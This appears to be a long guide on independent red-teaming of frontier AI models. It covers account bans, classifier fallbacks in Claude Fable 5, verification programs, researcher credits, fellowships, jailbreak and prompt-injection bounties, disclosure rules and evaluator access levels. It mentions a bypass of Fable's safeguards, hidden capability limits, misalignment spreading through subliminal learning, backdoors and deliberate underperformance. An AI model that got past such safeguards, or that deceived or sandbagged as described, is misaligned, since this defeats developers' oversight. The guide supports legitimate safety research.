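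A separate organisation account keeps a risky study apart from a research group's other work. The group should open it under its real name, before any warning or ban, and tell the developer what it is for, because opening an account to avoid detection is itself against the rules. The group should also allow time for identity checks. When OpenAI introduced them, one government ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, as *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access* reported. A separate project inside the existing organisation offers less protection, because OpenAI can block the whole organisation. Giving each researcher a stable safety identifier may limit a block to one person, though OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier.

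A research group can limit what it loses in a ban by saving every answer to its own computers as it arrives and buying credit in small amounts. It can also send its prompts in random order, so that if a ban comes halfway through, the answers it already has are still a fair sample of the planned test.

A written protocol dated before the first request gives the group stronger evidence than its word alone. It should state the research question, the kinds of prompts, who may see harmful answers and when the testing will stop. An ethics board's approval is worth attaching. The logs should record the details OpenAI requests in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* when a legitimate request is repeatedly blocked: the exact message, the model, the time and time zone, the request ID and a short description of the task.

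If a warning arrives, the group should pause the study and write to the model's developer, because under OpenAI's process continuing after a warning leads to a ban. If the account is already banned, the first appeal should include the authorisation, the protocol and the relevant logs. The developer with the export tool found that support staff treated the original appeal as final and referred every later message back to it.

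## When safeguards change the model being tested

A group that keeps its account may still not be testing the model it paid for, because the developer's safeguards can block a request, send it to a weaker model or make the chosen model's answer worse. If the group records only prompts and answers, its results won't show which of these happened.

### Blocked, rerouted or degraded

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, requests flagged on the website or in the apps go to Anthropic's latest Opus model, which is less capable, and the user is told which model answered. The API blocks flagged requests by default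 and returns a reason. API customers can choose automatic fallback to another model instead, and the response then records the switch.

Testers therefore have to save more than the text of each answer. *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*, a guide from the software vendor IntuitionLabs, explains that a blocked request returns the normal success code plus a refusal marker. A script that checks only for error codes will record it as an ordinary answer. The guide recommends recording the exact model, the time and any fallback.

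| What the safeguard does | What the tester can see | Likely mistake in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the request | A refusal category in the API response | Counting the block as the model's own refusal |
| Sends the request to another model | A notice in the app, or a record in the API response | Counting the other model's answer as Fable's |
| Weakens the answer | Possibly nothing | Counting a weakened answer as Fable's best effort |

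Suppose that Fable answers 70% of a study's prompts and fails on 10% of those, while the fallback model answers the other 30% and fails on 2% of those. The measured failure rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%, which is neither model's failure rate. Researchers can't work out the two rates from the 7.6% alone, because they would get the same result if Fable failed 10.9% of the time and the fallback model never failed, or if Fable never failed and the fallback model failed 25.3% of the time. Under the API's default settings, the 30% of prompts that went to the fallback model would get no answer, and the same study would measure a failure rate of 7% across all prompts.

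Logging which model answered separates a from b, but it can't show how Fable would have handled the prompts it never received. Those prompts aren't a random sample, because the classifier diverts the ones that look most dangerous. In this example, Fable's failure rate over the full set could be anywhere from 7%, if it would have handled every diverted prompt safely, to 37%, if it would have failed on all of them. A larger sample wouldn't help much, since the classifier would keep diverting the same kinds of prompts. Comparing 10% with 2% doesn't show which model is safer either, because each model answered different prompts. The group can at least fix that by sending the whole set to the fallback model directly and comparing the two models on the prompts that Fable answered.

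The mixture also changes over time. This would have affected the study of dangerous medical advice in 2026, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A journalist who asked it "What is protein?" was downgraded, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anyone who tested medical questions in the app that June may have been testing mostly Opus 4.8.

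In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to allow more everyday health questions, such as those about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its own tests. By then the fallback model was Opus 5. If a study's fallback share dropped by the same proportion, from 30% to 4.5%, while a and b stayed at 10% and 2%, the measured failure rate would rise from 7.6% to 9.6%. Fable would appear more dangerous even though neither model had changed.

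Switching to Opus doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers, and SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's apps reroute flagged requests, such as those for penetration testing, to Opus 4.8.

### When to test the whole product

If the group wants to know what a worried parent gets from the app, it should test the app with all its safeguards. The parent never uses Fable without them, so the combined rate of 7.6% is the right figure, as long as the test prompts resemble what parents ask. The group should still report the date and the share of fallbacks, because a later change to the classifier can make the result outdated.

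Testing the model alone matters more for learning what happens after someone gets past the classifiers, or whether a new round of training made the model itself safer. Anthropic can study these questions directly because it has a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, which it keeps for vetted partners. Its system card uses Mythos results to show the model's underlying capabilities and Fable results to show what the public gets. An outsider without access to Mythos can run only the Fable tests.

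The effect of safeguards on scores depends on the subject. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had broadly similar scores where the classifiers didn't fire, but on cybersecurity Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a much smaller gap on a scientific research benchmark, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. On some tests, a score for the public version means very little. Digital Applied (2026) points out that Anthropic left Fable 5 out of its ProgramBench results because rebuilding a compiled program sets off the cybersecurity classifiers.

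### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

For its first days on the market, Fable 5 had a safeguard that users weren't supposed to notice. On page 13 of a 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier AI development. Its examples were systems for the initial training of large models, software that spreads training across many computers, and AI chip design.

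Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quote the original. Anthropic's other new safeguards notified users, but this one would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would not fall back to another model. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by changing the prompt, by adding a steering vector (a pattern that pushes behaviour in a chosen direction) to the model's internal signals, or by retraining a small set of parameters.

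Fable's documentation mentioned the restriction, and the original wording ruled out rerouting requests, but some news reports got this wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said that Fable secretly rerouted requests and that its documentation didn't mention the restriction. Whether requests were rerouted matters to testers, because they can study a fallback model by sending it the same prompts. Nobody outside Anthropic could request the weakened Fable by name and compare it with the normal one.

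Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also quotes Anthropic's estimate that fewer than 0.1% of organisations would account for most of the affected traffic. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and made nearly all the affected requests, the limits would have applied to about 30% of their requests. AI laboratories probably send more traffic than the average customer, so the true share was probably lower, but it could easily have been hundreds of times higher than 0.03%.

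Objections began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Others complained that they had paid for answers Anthropic had deliberately made worse. Understanding AI reports a worry that academics might no longer be able to benchmark the model or use it for research in the public interest.

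Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, disputed the reasoning itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. If the aim was to slow AI down, he said, the leading laboratory should stop using its own top model for that work and let others use it.

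Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after release. A spokesperson apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company promised that users would see this "every time it happens" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It published the revised system card on June 11.

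*Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the restriction itself stayed, so Fable would still not help with frontier model development. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

Anthropic's main reason was that Claude could speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but classifiers also stop people who ignore the ban. The company later cited national security as well, saying it didn't want Claude to help American adversaries improve their chips.

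These reasons answer part of Howard's objection. Someone who worries about careless developers in particular can restrict them and keep working without contradiction, although that doesn't slow Anthropic. But the reasons don't justify hiding the restriction. Anthropic had made its distillation safeguard visible from the start, though in both cases a visible refusal might teach a rival which words to avoid. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also accepts the restriction as legitimate, even if the motive was partly commercial, but calls the concealment a serious mistake.

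### Which safety research the limits affected

The medical study, the bias audit and most jailbreak tests don't involve building large models, so the limits should not have affected them. The limits were most likely to affect tests of how well a model can do AI research. Safety researchers care about this ability because it could let a model speed up the development of its successors. Fable's score on such a test would have been too low, and the testers would have had no warning. Anyone who ran one in the first days after release should run it again.

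Visible fallback makes the problem easier to spot, but testers still can't make the measurement because they now get a refusal or an answer from Opus. Anthropic had METR, an outside evaluation group, test the model's research abilities before release, and says METR's findings were consistent with its own. Groups that Anthropic hasn't invited can't check that result on Fable.

Safety researchers also train models themselves, for example to test whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer. Anthropic says its classifiers are narrow and spare the vast majority of AI research, so they probably allow small experiments of this kind but may not allow large ones. A reader of Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* reported being flagged just for asking why few people had followed up a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning.

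Outsiders would find it hard to detect another hidden limit. They could write each task in two versions, one that mentions training a frontier language model and one that sets the same coding problem in weather forecasting. If Fable normally solved 70% of the tasks and the limit cut that to 50%, about 90 tasks in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference would show that the wording mattered, but not whether a safeguard or ordinary training caused it. The developer might also regard the rewording as an attempt to bypass its guardrails.

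### What the verification programs allow

Developers relax some safeguards for users they have vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access for security work. The lowest, Defense Access, is open to individuals, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. It relaxes the safeguards on defensive work such as analysing malware or confirming that a security flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

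An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out student cards, scans and digital licences. Applicants must also use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access won't allow long-lived keys, so people who run simple scripts at home will have more setup work.

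Only organisations can get Red Team Access, which covers authorised penetration testing and developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). They need background checks for staff and evidence of their work. A small firm without an industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive-security certificates and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. The third level, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

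All three levels include recent Mythos models, so an approved tester can give Mythos and Fable the same permitted security task and see what the classifiers prevent Fable from doing. Anthropic normally keeps all participants' data to monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals more permissive versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. IntuitionLabs describes the program as invite-only, though Anthropic now says on its Mythos 5.2 page that researchers can apply.

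OpenAI vets researchers and organisations through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). AppSec Santa (2026) reports that OpenAI limited one such model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders in April 2026. Individuals can also enrol, and Liu writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that he did so before applying to Anthropic's similar program.

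OpenAI's biology schemes are more restrictive. *Trusted access for biology research* asks for a verifiable identity, an organisational affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The *Life science research special access program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and gives them more detailed answers on subjects that could serve both medicine and weapons.

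| Program | Who can get in | What the developer relaxes | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid accounts | Safeguards on defensive security work | People without accepted ID; users of the free plan |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations with proof of security work | Safeguards on authorised attacks and exploit development | Individuals; very new firms without an accreditation |
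| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems | Safeguards on the highest-risk security testing | Nearly everyone else |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Vetted life-science researchers | Biology safeguards | People outside the field |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted researchers and organisations | Access to models for cyber defence | People OpenAI hasn't verified as defenders |
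| OpenAI, life-science special access | Select institutions with service agreements | Limits on detail in dual-use biology | Unaffiliated researchers |

None of these programs covers red teaming of the model itself. Anthropic's program uses "red team" in its older security sense and changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the ban on unauthorised jailbreaking still applies. OpenAI's route for vetted security users doesn't authorise attacks on its safeguards either. A researcher who wants to test a chatbot's answers about self-harm has no reason to apply to any of these programs. Anthropic also gives free credits to scientists, but the credits don't give them access to non-public models.

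Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, about the partnership through which it first shared Mythos, names "safety testers" among the groups the company wants to admit next. If that means people who test AI models, some of them could study Mythos with fewer safeguards. But Anthropic would choose them, so they wouldn't be independent.

### Protection against misuse, or a filter for institutions

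The case for tiered access is strongest in biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A poisoner might ask a model for the same steps. Vetting gives the developer information that the prompt doesn't contain, such as who the customer is and where she works, and it makes her easier to trace if she lied. Without vetting, a cautious developer would have to refuse both the scientist and the poisoner or withhold the model from everyone.

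The checks are better at confirming that an organisation exists than at revealing what it intends. A state-backed group with a registered company and certified staff could satisfy many of the requirements for Red Team Access, while a talented hobbyist with no company could not. This drawback seems acceptable when the tool can write working exploits, but it would be much harder to defend for a study of bias or medical advice, where the tester needs a reliable view of the model and poses little danger to anyone.

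Access to the strongest models has also depended on connections. Axios reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the preview version of Mythos, which by then had gone to more than 200 companies and governments. Defense Access improves on that because a lone researcher can apply online under published rules. Figures on how many individuals and small groups apply and are accepted would show whether the rules work as well for them as for large firms.

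Governments can restrict access further. In June, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic suspended Fable for everyone until July 1, according to DIGIT. During the suspension, outside testers could not use the model, whatever their credentials or nationality. Anthropic noted that other models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerability.

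After the Fable reversal, Lambert proposed a program that would give academics and nonprofit researchers the model without the safeguards. He accepted that Anthropic would want to know who its users were. The program would let these researchers measure what Fable's classifiers hide, but a researcher with no institution would still need someone to vouch for her.

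## Applying for researcher access, fellowships and bug bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic give some outside researchers free use of their models, pay others a stipend and reward a few for finding flaws. These schemes can cover much of a study's cost, but they are voluntary and the company decides who gets in. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) criticises the EU's AI Act for requiring red teaming without spelling out minimum conditions, and notes that British and American proposals on outside access weren't binding.

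### Free credits

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which last a year and work with any of the company's public models. Applicants must be currently affiliated with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, and be based in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI checks that the proposal fits the program's priorities and that the applicant and institution are genuine. It lists red teaming, under misuse, among the subjects it wants to support.

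An award of $1,000 would barely cover the medical-advice study on GPT-6.2 Astra at batch prices, including grading by a cheaper model. It wouldn't pay anyone's salary or cover the modest agent study, even with caching. To get more, a group that has used up its award has to submit a new application describing its progress.

The affiliation rule excludes hobbyists and probably most freelance security researchers. OpenAI also ties the credits to the institution named in the application, so people who change jobs, or doctoral students who move to another university, have to apply again.

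Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free credits for research on AI safety and alignment. It doesn't cover nonpublic or experimental models, so recipients test the same systems as paying customers. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company first granted access "in select cases" in 2022, before Claude was on sale. Later, in *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?*, Anthropic asked researchers to email a short plan with links to their previous work, and promised to contact them within a few business days. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company now receives thousands of applications a month and reviews them on the first Monday.

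Scientists can get much more through AI for Science, a separate Anthropic program that offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, according to *Expanding support for scientists*. It is for people who use Claude to do science, so a study of Claude's own failures isn't an obvious fit.

Researchers can also apply for publicly funded computing time through the US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. Computing time helps most with models that researchers can run themselves without API credits, such as Meta's Llama 2. The pilot has ties to the industry, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among its original partners.

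### Why credits don't bring permission

OpenAI invites proposals on red teaming but tells recipients of its credits that they must still follow its usage policy. That policy bans jailbreaking and "unsolicited safety testing", which rules out much of the work those proposals would involve.

An award recipient could argue that OpenAI solicited her tests by approving a proposal that described them. This argument is somewhat persuasive against the ban on unsolicited testing but less so against the ban on circumventing safeguards, and the program's explicit warning about the usage policy weakens it in both cases. Applicants should therefore describe their attacks in the application and ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that the award covers them.

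Anthropic bans unauthorised jailbreaking, with no exception for people using free credits, so a grant of credits permits jailbreaking only if Anthropic says it does.

Anthropic states that red teamers in its AI for Science program get no exemption from its usage policy or normal enforcement. The safety program's terms may differ, so applicants to that program should ask about them.

### Fellowships and OpenAI's red teaming network

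A fellowship pays for a researcher's time as well as her model usage. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and a mentor from the company, but no access to its internal systems. They can work remotely or in Berkeley, and OpenAI expects them to produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or data set.

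OpenAI says it puts research ability ahead of specific credentials, which could help a talented tester without a university post. But applicants must supply references, and someone who has worked alone may have nobody suitable to ask.

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and accepts people regardless of previous experience. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 in total, which is 60 times OpenAI's largest credit award. Anthropic says fellows mainly use public APIs and open models, and that their projects must fit the company's research priorities.

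One group of fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model picked up the preference, but only if both had started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after heavy filtering of the data. The work is useful to anyone who trains one model on another's output, but the fellows weren't independent testers, because Anthropic had chosen and funded them.

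Some fellowships come from organisations that don't build AI models. *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) advertises a fully funded five-month fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Constellation still has ties to OpenAI, because it provides workspace for the company's fellows and answers questions about their applications. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg) compares projects from four others: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg had spent several months applying for AI safety positions, mostly without success. One applicant's record can't establish how selective the field is, but it is a reason not to plan a study around a single application.

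OpenAI's red teaming network is closer to contract work. OpenAI vets applicants, then chooses which members to commission for each job. CyberScoop reports that some may work as little as five to ten hours a year. The work is authorized, but OpenAI decides what to test, so membership wouldn't help someone with her own research question.

### Bug bounties for safety flaws

A tester who spends a month showing that a safeguard works usually earns nothing from a bug bounty, even though that result may be as useful to the public as the discovery of a flaw.

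OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information and ways to bypass account controls. The best-defined category is prompt injection that makes another user's agent do something harmful or reveal that user's data. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum payment at $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible flaw reported with clear steps to fix it.

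The prompt injection must work at least half the time, which a researcher can demonstrate with few attempts. If an attack worked less than half the time, five independent attempts in a row would all succeed less than about 3% of the time, so five straight successes are good evidence. But the threshold excludes an attack that works once in 20 attempts, which could still do a lot of damage if someone sent it to a million users.

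Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples are making a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone can find with a search engine. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. The medical study would be unlikely to qualify because a tendency to give bad advice once in 10,000 conversations rarely has a specific fix. The same is true of most findings about bias.

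OpenAI runs private bounties for jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five biology safety questions in a set. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation, and only the Codex desktop app was in scope. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of biology red teamers and also considered new applicants. In July OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000.

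In an invite-only bounty in 2025, Anthropic let participants test safety classifiers it hadn't yet released and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The company said it limited entry so that it could give timely feedback, which is a fair reason when an expert has to read each submission.

Most participants in these contests are unlikely to earn much. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier bounty in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, an average of at least 16 hours each, trying to make a model answer ten forbidden questions. In a later public challenge, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and four teams shared $55,000, which would have been about $162 each if split equally among all participants.

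In 2026 Anthropic also began taking reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne. Alongside that program it published a draft scale that rates each jailbreak from 0 to 4. The rating combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

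The first score can cancel the others. Anthropic gives the example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, that would have been a severe jailbreak. Today it would rate 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The score is a sensible measure of immediate danger, but it can undervalue evidence of weaknesses in the safeguard. A trick that gets a harmless answer past a classifier today may get a dangerous one past it when the next model is more capable.

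The last score also depends on whether the technique is public. A technique scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score once it is public. A jailbreak's high official severity rating may therefore partly reflect the tester's decision to publish it. This is reasonable, because attackers can use published jailbreaks.

### What a tester may publish

OpenAI's biology bounty is the most restrictive. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement that covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". They can't publish even their failed attempts, which would help other researchers judge how strong the safeguards are. There is a good case for keeping a working biological jailbreak secret, but a weaker one for not telling the public how many people tried, how many succeeded and whether OpenAI fixed the problem.

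The terms are looser for people who report flaws outside that bounty. OpenAI requires anyone who uses its encrypted form for security incidents to share the information "unconditionally". A tester probably can't demand payment or an agreed publication date in exchange for a report, but the wording doesn't forbid her to publish later. The Safety Bug Bounty runs on the Bugcrowd platform and, SecurityWeek reports, follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty with some additions, so participants have reason to read both sets of rules before testing.

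Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell anyone that a flaw exists until they receive written notice. The company says it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to try its best to finish investigating promptly. But it sets no deadline for giving that notice, so a researcher who follows the policy can't tell a journal or conference when her paper can be published. Anthropic applies the same rule in its public bug bounty.

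Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time Anthropic waits before publishing flaws in other people's software from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the change takes effect in 2027, and that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* says its principles don't generally cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic.

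The difference is partly defensible. A programmer can often patch a software flaw in days, but Anthropic points out in its draft scale that some jailbreaks exploit a basic capability of the model and take a long time to fix. A strict 30-day limit could make such a jailbreak public while it still worked. However, the worry about rediscovery applies to Claude as much as to anyone else's software. Anthropic could set a default deadline and extend it for hard cases, so researchers would at least have a date to plan around.

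### How long each route takes

OpenAI reviews applications for credits in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants get their credits about four to six weeks after the review ends. If the university group applies on April 1, 2026, just after the March review, and the June review ends on June 30, the credits would arrive between July 28 and August 11, 17 to 19 weeks after the group applied.

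| Route for someone ready on April 1, 2026 | Decision | Work can begin |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for the API | None needed | April 1 |
| OpenAI credits | After the June review | July 28 to August 11 |
| Anthropic safety credits | Next review on April 6 | Once Anthropic adds the credits |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | By July 25 | September 14 |
| OpenAI biology bounty for GPT-5.5 | Rolling, from April 23 | On acceptance; testing ended July 27 |
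| Anthropic Fellows, May or July start | Applications closed January 12 | Not until a later round |

OpenAI's models changed faster than that. The company opened its biology bounty for GPT-5.5 on April 23, announced 11 weeks later that GPT-5.6 was also in scope, and dropped GPT-5.5 after July 27. The group's credits would have arrived on July 28 at the earliest. The group could have spent them on GPT-5.6, since the credits work with any public model, but any pilot results from the spring would have been about GPT-5.5. By November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

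Applicants can shorten the wait by applying shortly before a review. Someone who applied on May 31 would have waited eight to ten weeks for the same credits. Anyone who misses the December 2026 review will have to wait for the March one and would get credits in late April or May 2027. It also makes sense to propose testing "the current model" and name the exact version when the study begins.

Anyone can buy credits while an application is pending, and Anthropic invites researchers from all disciplines to do so. This helps a group that wants a grant to stretch its budget, but a student who applied because she had no budget still has to wait.

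### Favoritism, silence and dependence

Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that researcher-access programs were a poor substitute for independent access because the programs represented too few communities, lacked funding and weren't independent of the AI companies. Others complain that the companies favour people they already know and leave applicants without an answer.

The rules give known researchers an advantage. Anthropic began its 2025 jailbreak bounty with people from the previous one, and OpenAI invites biology testers from a list of people it already trusts. References and institutional affiliations also help known researchers. But experience matters in this work, and OpenAI says it is especially interested in supporting researchers with few resources. This doesn't show that either company turns down its critics. Outsiders would need to know who applied and who got in to test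 that.

OpenAI's application page and FAQ don't give the number of applicants or awards. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, but outsiders can't tell how selective its program is without knowing how many awards it makes. After every round, each company could publish how many people applied and how many succeeded, broken down by type of institution. If well-known university laboratories received most of the awards, the reason might be that their proposals were better, but outsiders would have a pattern to investigate.

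The complaint about silence is partly right. Anthropic says it gets too many applications to AI for Science to reply individually to unsuccessful applicants. Volume is a problem for the safety program too. If it received 3,000 applications a month and staff spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time staff. But an automatic rejection takes almost no time to send, and applicants would then know to look for money elsewhere. OpenAI promises to email every applicant after the review.

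Researchers' dependence on the companies they study is the most serious problem, because it can affect research without anyone interfering. According to Anthropic, more than 80% of its first group of fellows produced papers and more than 40% later joined the company full-time. A fellow who hopes for a job has a reason to choose a topic her mentors will like. OpenAI's credits create a milder version of the same pressure, since a researcher who needs more has to ask the company she is studying.

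Some of the fellows' papers are also evidence against the charge. They cover agentic misalignment, in which AI agents act against the interests of the people they work for, and responding to new jailbreaks, both unflattering topics for the industry. So company money doesn't prevent researchers from publishing about failures, but it probably has more influence on which failures they study. Studies of misaligned models fit Anthropic's priorities, but a fellow would be less likely to propose investigating how often Anthropic bans researchers by mistake.

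Written limits on the company's control over publication can help. In a pilot that let outsiders study how people use Claude, Anthropic restricted its review to user privacy, its own confidential information, material that could help people break its usage policy, and the accuracy of the research. Its partners could publish everything else, including inconvenient findings. Those terms are much better than a general right of approval, though in red teaming, material that could help people break the policy could include every prompt that worked. The partners also never saw the raw conversations, which stayed on Anthropic's servers, so they depended on the company for the data.

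## Testing by commissioned evaluators and auditors

Free credits and fellowships mostly give outsiders the same models that paying customers use. Commissioned evaluators can get more access, such as to a model before its release or a version without its safeguards. The best known are METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; and the UK AI Security Institute. Developers often give them access without being legally required to.

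### The terms of access

Each developer decides who gets access and negotiates the terms separately. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke and say the public rarely sees them, so outsiders can't easily tell what an evaluator gave up in exchange for access. Even the UK institute depends on the companies' consent, and it has faced losing access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic as a result.

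British taxpayers fund the UK institute. Outsiders usually can't see the terms private evaluators work under, including payment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

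Commissioned testing also comes with confidentiality terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists nondisclosure agreements and agreed rules of engagement among the safeguards a developer can use. Developers have legitimate secrets to protect. A leaked method for bypassing a classifier would help attackers, and an evaluator who works for several companies could reveal one company's secrets to another. But the same agreements can keep embarrassing results from the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details that aren't central to the results, which would protect most secrets without hiding the findings.

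In return, evaluators see information that no customer does. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety classifiers, along with known weaknesses and the scores the classifiers assigned. Some disclosures contain much less information. OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, which was useful to know, but METR couldn't verify this itself.

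### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. The university group from earlier sections would fall below the lowest level, because it can test only the commercial product.

| Level | Access to the model | What the developer discloses | What a tester can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Queries before release, including to versions without safety training or classifiers; the model's raw reasoning | System prompt, list of safeguards, outline of training topics | Obvious vulnerabilities; whether the model can't do something or merely refuses |
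| 2: grey-box | Level 1, plus retraining on the tester's own data, token probabilities, sampling settings and classifier responses | Level 1, plus internal test methods and tool configurations | Abilities hidden behind refusals; weak spots in classifiers; more precise failure rates |
| 3: white-box | Level 2, plus the model's internal activity, retraining with custom objectives and the classifiers themselves | Level 2, plus full internal test reports and details of the training data | Behaviour that prompts miss entirely, including deliberate underperformance |

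Level 1 offers far more than the black-box access an ordinary customer gets. In the Claude Fable 5 example, an outsider couldn't learn how the model would have handled the 30% of prompts that its classifiers diverted. An evaluator at Level 1 could switch the classifiers off, send Fable the whole set and measure its failure rate directly. She could also query a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse, and read the model's reasoning to see whether it gave a poor answer because it lacked the knowledge or because it withheld it.

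She would still have to find failures by sampling, and no sample covers everything people might type. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is an odd phrase, she could send a million ordinary prompts without using it.

At Level 2, she can use token probabilities to measure how likely some rare failures are without waiting for them to happen. Suppose a dangerous answer begins with three particular tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10%, each calculated after the tokens before it. The chance that the model starts its answer this way is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. She would have to sample about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing that opening at least once. But the calculation covers only one wording, and the model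 can phrase the same dangerous answer in countless other ways.

The other main gain is that an evaluator can retrain the model to remove its refusals and then test what it can do. This gives a better upper limit on the danger if someone later gets past the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues class retraining as grey-box access when the evaluator supplies only the data. At Level 3, the evaluator can also change the training objective and look for internal signs that a model is deliberately underperforming.

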